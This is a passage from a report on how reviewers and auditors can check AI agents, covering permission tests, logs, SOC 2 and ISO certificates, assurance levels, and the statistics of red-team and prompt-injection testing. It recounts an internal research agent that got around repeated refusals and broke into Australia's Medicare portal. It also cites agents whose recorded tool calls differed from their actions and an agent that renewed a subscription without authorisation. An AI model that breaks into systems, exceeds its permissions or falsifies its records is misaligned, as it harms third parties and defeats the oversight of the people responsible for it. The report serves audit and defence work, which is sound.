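A reviewer can test the policy more directly by turning it into a claim, such as "the agent opens only the orders of the customer who wrote in". The quickest check is to test the agent's effective permissions, which does not involve the model. An administrator displays the account's rights in the order system itself, and the reviewer watches an engineer use the agent's credential to request an order that belongs to a made-up customer. If the order opens, the agent has access that the documentation rules out.

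The reviewer can then check the logs to see whether the agent has used that access. The reviewer chooses the dates and checks whether each order the agent opened belongs to the customer in the conversation. If the log records both the order and the customer, a short program can do this for all 30 days, and the reviewer can read a sample of the conversations. Finding no mismatches would be good news, but it would not show that the policy is enforced, because the model may simply have followed its instructions so far, or nobody may have attacked it.

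In a supervised test, the retailer sets up two fictitious customers, and the reviewer emails the agent as one of them, hiding a request for the other's address in the message. With the retailer's agreement, the reviewer can also submit the series of £99 claims, which would be fraud if an outsider tried it. OpenAI advises companies to test controls at the boundary, which here means the point where the order or payment system accepts or refuses a request. The reviewer can see which system stopped the attempt, whether the log recorded it, and how long the duty engineer took to act.

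The current configuration sometimes doesn't match the logs. The account may be properly restricted today even though last month's log includes orders from strangers. Somebody has probably tightened the restrictions since then, and the change history should show when. If they did so the day before the review, the reviewer can also ask whether the review prompted the change.

Official guidance supports this kind of checking. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reported the advice of the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners in May 2026. The agencies want operators to:

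- give agents the minimum privileges for the task, and check authorisation for each request instead of relying on a check at start-up;
- decide for themselves which actions need human approval, without leaving that decision to the agent;
- log tool use in a form that people can read, and record changes to identities and privileges;
- keep agents from writing to logs, and hold any request to delete a log until a person approves it.

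They also recommend regular third-party reviews of "privileged architectures", the parts of a system with the most power. A reviewer can turn this advice into a checklist, but operators that cite the guidance still have to show that they follow it.

### The Medicare portal case

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament, describes an internal agent that was assigned to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal, run by the government agency Services Australia.

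The agent found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". It took much longer for anyone to find out:

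| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal (early on 19 June in Australia) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident, after a review covering billions of agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
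| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability |
| 24 September | The Australian government announces the breach |

The public learned of the Medicare breach 14 weeks after it happened. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint about the delay. He also said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the intrusion.

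Nobody could have found the breach of Australia's Medicare portal by testing ChatGPT. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, OpenAI said the incident arose during an internal evaluation, so the agent was not a product that customers could try, although it was acting on real websites. Services Australia could examine its own server for strange requests, but it would have needed OpenAI's records to learn what task the agent had, which safeguards OpenAI had removed, and whether the same agent had attacked anyone else.

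A reviewer inside OpenAI in late June could have asked what would happen when a research agent was refused. Albanese said the portal had repeatedly told the agent "no" before the agent found a way around the blocks. Records of the run and the network rules for evaluations might have shown that nothing made the agent stop.

However, OpenAI had those records from the start and still took nearly eight weeks to document the incident. It found the activity in a review it began after the Hugging Face attack, so the records helped only once somebody had a reason to search them. An external reviewer could easily have missed one run among billions. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, as the retailer does, the evidence would have disappeared in mid-July.

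People outside OpenAI were later able to add to the account, but they needed traces of the agents' activity to do so. ASPI's *AI labs confront a wave of agent-security incidents* (2026) summarises an ABC News report on the newly available traces. Researchers who reviewed them found that agents had spent almost a week trying different tactics to obtain Australian health data. Government investigators found no evidence that the agents had reached non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

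### What an inside review can miss

Operators do not always know which agents they have. Somebody in the retailer's marketing department might connect an agent to the order system with their own login and never tell the security team. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend keeping a registry of agents and regularly comparing it with those running. A reviewer can also list every account that made a request to the order system last month and ask who or what uses it, although the marketing agent's requests would still look like the employee's.

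The operator may also choose which records the reviewer sees. Records may also be missing by accident, for example if an export tool leaves out very long conversations. When METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, they had to ask how the company had put together the data, and they requested a more comprehensive set of transcripts. Even a fair sample can miss a rare fault. If one lookup in 200 opens the wrong customer's order, a random sample of 100 lookups has about a 61% chance of containing no such error.

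An accurate summary figure can still mislead. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic as unmonitored. The monitors that read the agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack, so that small share included some of the riskiest work. A reviewer given a coverage figure should ask what the monitoring leaves out.

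Some records are missing or wrong. METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was absent from the transcripts because the computing environments had reset or runs had ended early. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, the agents had used techniques that could make the recorded tool calls differ from what they had done. The work on site took six days instead of the planned two, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000. The retailer's logs would be far smaller, but reviewing an agent that handles millions of conversations could also be expensive.

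A reviewer with plenty of documents can still overlook an ordinary software flaw, as McKinsey's hired testers apparently did with Lilli. The operator may also withhold material it considers confidential.

The best protection against faulty agent logs is to compare them with records that the agent cannot alter. The retailer's order system should keep its own record of order lookups, and any lookup missing from the agent's log needs an explanation. This works less well when an attacker acts through the agent's account. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The entries look legitimate because they carry the agent's name, so the two sets of logs could match and still not reveal the attack.

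## The case for relying on certificates and published assurance reports

Few customers could afford an inspection like the ones METR carried out at Anthropic and OpenAI, and no supplier could host one for every customer who asked. The hypothetical retailer may buy software from forty companies. It employs nobody who could judge a model developer's access controls, and the developer could not let thousands of business customers search logs that contain one another's data. Usually, one qualified auditor inspects the evidence and everyone else relies on the auditor's report.

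Sharing one audit among many customers saves a great deal of money. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that even the lightest audit they propose for a leading AI company would cost $300,000 to $600,000. If 1,000 customers shared an audit at the higher figure, each would pay $600. If each commissioned its own, they would spend $600 million in total, and the developer would have to host 1,000 teams. A shared auditor can also read confidential material, and an auditor who has examined several developers can tell an unusual weakness from a common one.

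Brundage and colleagues also argue that credible audits would help careful developers compete. Safety work costs money, and careless developers can make similar promises for less. Buyers who can't tell careful developers from careless ones have little reason to pay the higher price. Audits would let them see the difference, provided they read the auditor's report and don't just look for a logo.

### From a company's claim to an auditor's opinion

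The best-known reports of this kind in the software industry follow the System and Organization Controls (SOC) framework of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A SOC 2 report covers a company that provides a service to others. The company's managers describe the system in writing, list its controls (safeguards such as encryption or regular access reviews), and sign a statement that these controls are good enough to meet the company's commitments. The auditor then gathers evidence and gives an opinion on that statement.

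The auditor judges a company's controls against criteria set by the accountants' institute, the AICPA. The *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) covers five categories, but the company chooses which of them to include and which controls to use. The examination may cover the whole organisation, one division or a single function, so two companies' SOC 2 reports may cover very different things.

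Suppose a company claims that a manager approves every new administrator account. The auditor gets a list of the 60 accounts created during the year and asks for the approval records for 25 of them. If two records are missing, the auditor notes an exception and decides whether the lapse is serious enough to qualify the opinion, which means stating a reservation in it. A report can therefore list several failures and still reach a favourable conclusion, so someone who reads only the opinion may not learn about them.

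### SOC 2, SOC 3 and ISO/IEC 42001

| Document | What the auditor concludes | Time covered | Who may read the full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | The description is fair and the controls are well designed | One date | Customers, prospective customers, partners and regulators who understand the system |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | The controls also worked in practice | A period, such as three or twelve months | The same readers as for Type 1 |
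| SOC 3 | The controls meet the same criteria as in SOC 2, with less detail in the report | Usually a period | Anyone |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation runs an AI management system that meets the standard | Usually three years, with yearly checks | Anyone can see the certificate, but the audit report normally stays with the company |

METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025) shows how little assurance a Type 1 report gives. The auditor, Insight Assurance, concluded that, as of 1 August 2025, METR had suitably designed the security controls on its platform for running AI evaluations, but it did not test whether they worked. It said they would meet METR's commitments "if its controls operated effectively". Insight Assurance signed the report on 16 December, four and a half months after the date it had examined. Baker Tilly, an accounting firm, says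 Type 1 reports are uncommon and give readers less comfort.

In a Type 2 report, the auditor also judges whether the controls worked throughout a period. *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists the report's contents: the description of the system, the managers' signed statement, the auditor's opinion, and each test and its result. OneMeta's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 2)* (2025) covers three months, while the British technology company ANS (2025) chose a full year. The length matters because some controls operate infrequently. METR, for example, reviews its users' access every quarter, so an auditor with a three-month period would probably see only one such review.

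Access to SOC 2 reports is restricted because readers need to know how the supplier's controls fit with their own. OpenAI gives its latest report to authenticated users of its *Trust Portal*. The business software company Salesforce also offers OpenAI's *SOC 2 Report* on its compliance website, but readers must first accept a binding confidentiality agreement. A shopper who wants to know whether a retailer's support agent is safe would not normally qualify to read one.

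SOC 3 reports are for the general public. They omit the auditor's individual tests and results, so a reader cannot tell, for example, whether the auditor found two missing approvals or none.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which includes an organisation's AI policies, the people responsible for them, and its methods for assessing risks and correcting mistakes. The organisation selects controls and explains its choices in a statement of applicability. Independent certification bodies audit the system.

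If the retailer had this certificate, its customers would know that it had a process for assessing the risks of its support agent, but not whether anyone had tested if a customer's email could open a stranger's order. OpenAI's portal lists certificates under four other ISO standards, all about security or privacy, so a buyer who sees "ISO certified" should ask which standard the supplier means.

Some public listings consist of a company's own answers, which may be accurate but which no auditor has checked. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024), for example, is a Level 1 entry, for which a company answers a set of yes/no questions about itself.

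### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors also report with different levels of confidence. For limited assurance, an auditor does less work and reports finding nothing to suggest that a claim is wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to state that the claim is right in all important respects. An auditor who spent a day with the retailer's logs might report finding no sign that the agent had opened strangers' orders. The auditor would need to compare the agent's log with the order system's records for January to June before stating that the agent had opened none in that period.

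SOC 2 reports use "reasonable assurance" in two ways. Insight Assurance, the auditor, sought reasonable assurance that METR's statement was correct. METR had stated only that its controls would give reasonable assurance of meeting its commitments. The auditor can therefore be right even if the company suffers a breach.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that develop the most capable models.

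| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, internal records, interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
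| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Verified hardware, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor might report that it reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for leading AI developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits.

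When the levels were set out, AAL-3 was considered very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. This is a serious limitation because auditors at the two lower levels assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so anyone who relies on such an audit depends on the company's honesty as well as the auditor's skill.

The levels also apply only to developers, not to businesses like the retailer that just use their models. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a business would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model or system. The retailer's auditor would therefore need a second audit to rely on.

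The auditor may have reasons to be lenient. Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, and Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their income from a few large clients. They also describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes a clean audit rules out fraud while auditors see their job as more modest.

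Professional bodies can discipline auditors, but usually only after somebody complains. The AICPA's page on *System and Organization Controls* carries a notice that the institute is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor. The notice does not establish that the allegations are true, but it lists failures that would lead the institute to act against its members, including work that falls short of professional standards, a missing licence, and failure to enrol in peer review, in which other accountants check a firm's work. A customer can ask about the licence and the peer review before relying on a report.

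### Gaps when the service is an agent

A company's certificate may not cover its agent. OpenAI told business users of Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent, that its SOC 2 and ISO attestations did not cover the early-access product. It also warned them that controls elsewhere in their workspace did not automatically apply to Atlas, and advised caution with confidential or regulated data. This may have changed, and buyers can check OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table of products and frameworks updated on 28 July 2026.

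Even for products in scope, a SOC 2 report covers only the categories chosen for it. OpenAI's latest report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, but not processing integrity, which concerns whether a system's processing is complete, accurate and authorised. Of the five categories, processing integrity is probably the most relevant to the invoice agent that renewed a subscription without authorisation. The security category can still include controls on who may access an agent, but a buyer should not assume that the auditor examined whether the agent's actions were right.

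OpenAI's SOC 2 report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, a period that includes the day an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal. Customers should not expect a SOC 2 report to warn them about such an event. OpenAI describes the report's scope as a list of products and services, and the auditor could have examined all of them correctly without looking at an internal agent. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports little evidence that outside assurance in the industry extends to company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks, and notes that such assurance still largely excludes internal use of new models before release.

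Suppliers are another common exclusion. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains the carve-out method, in which a company mentions a supplier's service in its report but leaves the supplier's controls out of the examination. METR used this method for Amazon Web Services, which hosts its platform. Insight Assurance therefore did not evaluate Amazon's controls, and METR's description does not disclose them. If a company that sells support agents did the same with its model developer, a customer would have to get the developer's report separately and check that the two reports fit together.

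A company can instead choose the inclusive method, which brings the supplier's controls into the examination. In a separate report, called SOC for Cybersecurity, managers take responsibility for every control in their security programme, including those that a third party performs. Anyone may normally read this report. It offers broader coverage but less evidence, because it does not describe the auditor's individual tests.

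For an agent, the controls that a supplier leaves to its customers are probably the most important gap. ANS's managers claim that its controls worked only if its customers and suppliers also applied the controls ANS had assumed they would. Suppose a report on the retailer's order system had a similar condition, that each customer must restrict the accounts it creates. The retailer gave its agent an account that can open any order. The agent could email addresses to strangers even if the report correctly found that all the supplier's own controls worked.

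A SOC 2 report might not fill that gap. SOC 2 is for companies that provide services to other organisations, so a shop that sells only to the public would not normally need a report. The retailer could collect a favourable report from every supplier without anyone having examined the settings it chose itself. The Journal of Accountancy wrote in 2016 that a report gives a customer's managers useful information but does not relieve the customer of responsibility for risk.

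A certificate can also become outdated. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appeared roughly every 110 days, or about three during a twelve-month audit period. An operator can change an agent much faster than that. If the retailer connected a tool for changing delivery addresses the day after an audit ended, the certificate on its website would look the same. Brundage and colleagues call such changes configuration drift and propose that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold.

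At least one newer scheme, the AIUC-1 standard launched by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in 2025, tests agents directly. It requires outside tests, repeated at least every quarter, of whether an attacker can manipulate an agent, whether the agent produces harmful output, and whether it makes tool calls it shouldn't. These tests could well include sending the agent an email with a hidden request for somebody else's address, which an ordinary SOC 2 auditor would have no particular reason to do.

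Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work for the company, mention its standard as an example of how insurers could offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. An insurer has good reason to want accurate tests because it pays when an agent fails, but if it also promotes its own standard, it gains when more businesses adopt that standard. A test of the agent as the vendor sells it may also not apply to a customer who has connected more tools.

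### Full documents for regulators, shorter ones for the public

Some rules for AI developers create two versions of a document. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model and their safety framework, which sets out how they manage severe risks. The AI Office generally receives these without redactions.

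The public gets only summarised versions, which signatories publish where this is necessary to assess or reduce severe risks. Signatories may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, but a published model report should still describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms. A developer has some room to argue that a summary is not "necessary" and so need not be published.

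California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, along with a transparency report when they release a new model. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

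SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, but it does not routinely give the state an unredacted copy of the framework. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the state learns something about internal agents that customers do not. However, an incident on the scale of the Medicare breach might never appear in an assessment of catastrophic risk.

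Brundage and colleagues judged that the EU Code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, while California's SB 53 and a similar New York law fully cover only information security. Neither the Code nor SB 53 would require the retailer to publish anything about its support agent, because both apply to developers of highly capable models and not to the shops that rent them.

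## What a clean result from outside testing proves

A tester might email the hypothetical retailer's support agent for a week and never obtain another customer's address. That is some evidence about the risk, but specialists disagree about how much it should change anyone's estimate. Real attackers would have met the same refusals, but the agent's account may still have access to every order.

### One success against many failures

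If the agent discloses the address on the tester's second account, the flaw is real no matter how many other attempts fail, provided the model didn't make the address up, which the tester can easily check. But one success doesn't show how often the attack works or whether anyone else has used it.

A failed attack shows only that one email, sent once from one account to the version of the agent running that day, did not work. The same email might work on the tenth try, and a different one might work immediately. As *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points out, an attacker can use any attack and needs only one to succeed.

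Some clean results are close to conclusive. Ordinary software usually treats identical requests the same way, so if a tester tries all 200 of a server's endpoints without logging in and the server refuses every request, the tester has good evidence that those endpoints required a login that day. Clean results from testing a model are less conclusive, because the model's replies vary and attackers can keep rewriting the emails they send it.

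### What 300 failed attacks show

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a drug trial finds no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three for samples larger than 30. If an event does not occur in *n* trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. After 300 failed attacks on the retailer's agent, the upper limit on the success rate is therefore about 1%.

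The rule follows from the probability that every attack fails. If each of *n* attacks succeeds independently with probability *p*, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%, which for 300 attacks is 0.99%. A higher success rate could still produce 300 failures, but less than 5% of the time.

An attack that succeeds less than 1% of the time can still do a lot of harm. If the true rate is 0.5%, a test of 300 attempts has a 22% chance (0.995³⁰⁰) of finding nothing. If the agent later read 10,000 malicious emails of the same kind, about 50 would succeed. An attacker who sent only 300 would have a 78% chance of at least one success.

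Larger tests help, but the number of trials needed rises quickly as failures become rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that to keep the chance of missing a failure below 5%, a tester needs 299 trials if the failure occurs 1% of the time, 2,995 if it occurs 0.1% of the time, and 29,956 if it occurs 0.01% of the time. Staff at the retailer would probably notice a test that sent 30,000 strange emails.

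These figures hold only if the trials are independent, and a tester's emails often aren't. Suppose the tester wrote 12 emails and made 25 variations of each. If the model recognises one variation as an attack, it will probably recognise many of the others from the same email. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group and ρ measures how closely the results within a group agree. With groups of 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 300 emails are equivalent to about 88 independent ones. As a rough guide, the upper limit rises from 1% to 3.4%.

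A total can also hide how little testing each kind of harm received. If the 300 emails were divided equally among six goals, such as stealing an address or obtaining a false refund, each goal got only 50 attempts, and the upper limit for each is about 6%.

Kaur also argues against dismissing clean results. If an agent fails 1% of the time, 520 independent trials should produce about five failures. Finding none multiplies the odds of a 0.5% failure rate, relative to 1%, by about 14. A single failure in 520 would also favour the lower rate, though less strongly. The same clean run hardly helps distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%, because both rates would usually produce no failures.

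Outside testing can reasonably be used to estimate how often an agent makes common mistakes. It is less useful for determining whether an attacker can get in at all, because a clean run never quite rules that out, while one reproducible success is enough to prove it.

Testers also need to consider kinds of failure they haven't thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that statisticians use to estimate the chance that the next animal they see will belong to a new species. The adapted method estimates an upper limit on the chance that an agent's next session will contain a new kind of failure. Testers can recalculate this limit after every session and stop when it is low enough, a procedure that would invalidate many ordinary confidence limits.

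The researchers tried the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, in which they had identified 538 categories of failure. With accurate labels, they needed an average of 3,045 sessions to conclude that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. The retailer's support agent can probably fail in fewer ways than a coding agent, but a week of emails is still unlikely to reveal every way it could fail.

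### Attackers who adapt

Both methods assume that the tests resemble what the agent will face later, or differ from it in a known way. Li and colleagues' basic method draws its test sessions from the same mix of tasks as real use, but an attacker deliberately departs from that mix. If 300 emails fail, the attacker can study the replies and write a new email unlike any of the 300.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. They used considerable resources, so a casual fraudster would probably do worse. Still, the original figures measured resistance to the attacks in the original tests and were a poor guide to how the defences would handle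 other attacks.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes tests of agents that ran on a Claude model from October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The strongest attack that testers developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time, on tasks they had not used during development. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces, which suggests that an attacker can prepare without knowing the details of the target.

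In the same experiment, making 25 attempts at each of five harmful tasks also raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The model is now old and the percentages do not describe current models, but later work still finds a gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that some of the strongest defences against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. That comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on 40 they had selected as vulnerable.

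Developers can train a model on the attacks that defeated its predecessor, but this may not protect it against new ones. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that examples written by hand cover too few possibilities. In a later public competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but some models had far more successful attacks against them than others.

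Good outside testers adapt too, but then they can't count each email as a separate trial. In Kaur's terms, an expert who sends 100 emails, choosing each one based on the last reply, has run one trial. One clean trial rules out very little, because the calculation behind the rule of three then gives an upper limit of 95%.

A clean result from an expert can still be valuable if the expert would probably have found a serious flaw. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign of attacks succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If a failure occurs on 0.1% of prompts in an unsafe system and 0.05% in an acceptable one, an ordinary test set would need roughly 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence.

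Somebody has to try a campaign on systems with known flaws to know that it would catch 90% of unsafe systems. The retailer could give a copy of its agent an account that can open any order, then see how often the testers discover the flaw. Without the retailer's help, testers could build an imitation, but they would have to guess which tools and safeguards to include. Kaur says that AI laboratories almost never report how often their testing methods detect a known problem.

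One recent result suggests that a defence outside the model is easier to trust. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds, making more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each response before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

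The rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.02% on that filter's failure rate, but the attacks were adaptive, so the figure isn't reliable. A reviewer who can read the filter's code has a better reason for confidence, because they can see what it blocks and what it was never meant to do. A check on outgoing text, for example, would not stop the retailer's agent from issuing a false refund.

### What a permission review adds

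Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change an estimate. As an example with invented figures, suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that the retailer's agent has an over-broad token, a credential that gives access to more orders than the agent needs. If it does, an outside test has a 20% chance of finding the problem, and a review of the agent's permissions has a 95% chance. Neither method raises false alarms.

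Among 1,000 such retailers, 300 would have an over-broad token. Outside tests would expose 60 of these and miss 240. The 700 retailers with properly restricted tokens would also get a clean result, so 240 of the 940 retailers with clean results (25.5%) would still have the flaw. Permission reviews would find 285 of the 300 flawed tokens and miss 15, so only 15 of the 715 retailers with clean results (2.1%) would have the flaw.

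| Evidence (invented figures) | Chance of missing an over-broad token | Chance that the token is over-broad after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 30% |
| Outside test | 80% | 25.5% |
| Permission review | 5% | 2.1% |
| Both, if their misses are unrelated | 4% | 1.7% |
| A test that gives the same result either way | 100% | 30% |

A clean outside test changes the estimate by less than five percentage points because the test would usually be clean even if the agent had a flaw. It would take 14 independent outside tests, all clean, to lower the estimate more than one clean permission review does. Testers who use the same techniques would not be independent, because if one misses an attack, the others probably will too.

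The estimate depends heavily on the invented detection rates. If skilled testers had an 80% chance of exposing the token, their clean result would reduce the estimate to 7.9%. A clean result from a careless permission review that found only half of over-broad tokens would reduce it only to 17.6%. The review could miss even more if the reviewer relied on the retailer's documentation, which says the account is restricted, and never checked the order system.

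Outside testing sometimes cannot help at all. Suppose the retailer has two possible configurations. In one, the order system blocks access to a stranger's order. In the other, the system would open the order, but in every test the model refuses to request it. An outsider gets identical replies from both, so the last row of the table applies and the estimate stays at 30%. The difference matters if someone writes an email that fools the model, because only the first configuration would still block access.

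Other settings don't affect the agent's reply to any email. A customer can't tell from the replies whether the retailer keeps its logs for 30 days or 300, or whether an engineer reads the alerts at night. Goyal and colleagues found that auditors can sometimes make up for limited access to a model by sending more queries, but extra queries can't reveal a setting that has no effect on the replies.

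Outside testers can conclude less from a clean result if the operator wants to deceive them. If a retailer's software recognised testers' accounts and sent their emails to a more restricted agent, a clean result would apply only to that agent. Ordinary-looking accounts make testers harder to recognise, but testers still can't prove that they reached the same agent as everyone else.

### When a result expires

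Test results go out of date. The 300 failed attacks provide no evidence about a tool that an engineer connects the next day. The developer may also update the model the retailer rents, and the retailer may not know exactly what changed. Li and colleagues point out that if the chance of failure can change arbitrarily between trials, past trials provide no information about the next one.

Risk can change even if nobody touches the configuration. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that auditors should monitor systems throughout their use, because the data a system receives may shift after deployment, people adapt to its responses, and they find new uses for it. For the retailer, a new refund scam shared on a forum could quickly make last month's test emails unrepresentative.

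An auditor does not have to repeat the whole audit after every change. Correcting a customer-facing address in the instructions is unlikely to matter much. A new model, a new tool or a credential with broader access should trigger another test. If the retailer restricts the agent's account and changes nothing else, a previous clean result probably still holds. An outsider usually can't apply these rules because the operator makes the changes in private.

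A signed configuration record can help with this. The operator puts the agent's instructions, tool list, permissions and model version into a file, and a program calculates a short code, called a hash, from it. Even a small change to the file produces a different hash. The operator signs the hash with a private digital key, and an independent service records the date.

If the retailer published the hash, outsiders could see when the configuration changed, and therefore when their results might no longer apply, without learning anything about the agent's instructions. An auditor who later received the file could recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody had altered the file since the retailer signed it. The signature would not show that the file was complete or that the agent was using it. For example, the file might list the account as able to open only one customer's orders while the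 order system lets it open them all.

Attested execution provides stronger evidence about what is running. Some processors can hash software as it loads and sign the result with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The auditor sends a fresh random number, which the processor includes in its signed reply so that nobody can reuse an old reply. If the signature is valid and the hash matches that of the version the auditor examined, a genuine processor of that type loaded that software.

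The auditor must still check that customers' emails reach that machine. The hash may also omit anything the software fetches after it starts, such as new instructions or a longer list of tools. Most of the retailer's important settings are in other companies' systems, including the rented model and the order software, and each supplier would have to provide its own attestation. The method also depends on the chip's security and the manufacturer's honesty.

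Neither technique makes an agent safe, since an operator can sign and run a bad configuration as easily as a good one. They help an auditor connect a finding to a particular version, so a permission review from March can still be useful in April if the auditor can confirm that the permissions haven't changed.

### The case for repeating outside tests

Outside testers can address much of this by testing again. A tester who keeps a record of every attack that once worked can rerun them all each week and quickly learn whether an update has reopened an old flaw. Brave's retests of Comet showed that this can work without access to the company's code.

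Repeated tests can also find new flaws, even if each test is weak. Suppose a change gives the agent a token with overly broad permissions, and each weekly test has an independent 20% chance of finding it. Testers then have a 67% chance of finding the token within five weeks and an 89% chance within ten. An annual permission review might be much more likely to find it than any single weekly test, but the flaw could have existed for 11 months by then.

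The tests have to change as well. An operator that sees the same 300 emails every week can train the model to refuse them, or block them with a filter, without fixing the account. For this reason, Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep some test material private. Testers can choose some of the attacks using CAISI's analysis of the competition, which found that attacks that worked against more robust models were particularly likely to work against weaker ones, but not the reverse.

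Regular testing may also deter neglect. If the retailer expects a stranger to try the £99 refund trick and publish the result, it has a stronger reason to limit small refunds beforehand. This effect seems plausible but is hard to measure, because nobody outside the retailer sees the flaws it fixed in anticipation of a test. The incentive is weaker for problems that testers can't detect, such as the retailer deleting its logs after 30 days.

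## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

Giving auditors more access may help them find problems that outside tests miss, but companies resist this because it can expose trade secrets and private data. Researchers can measure how much the access helps by building models with a known flaw and giving auditors different amounts of access to find it. Their results are mixed, and most concern access to a model's internals rather than to an agent's permissions or logs.

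### The argument before the experiments

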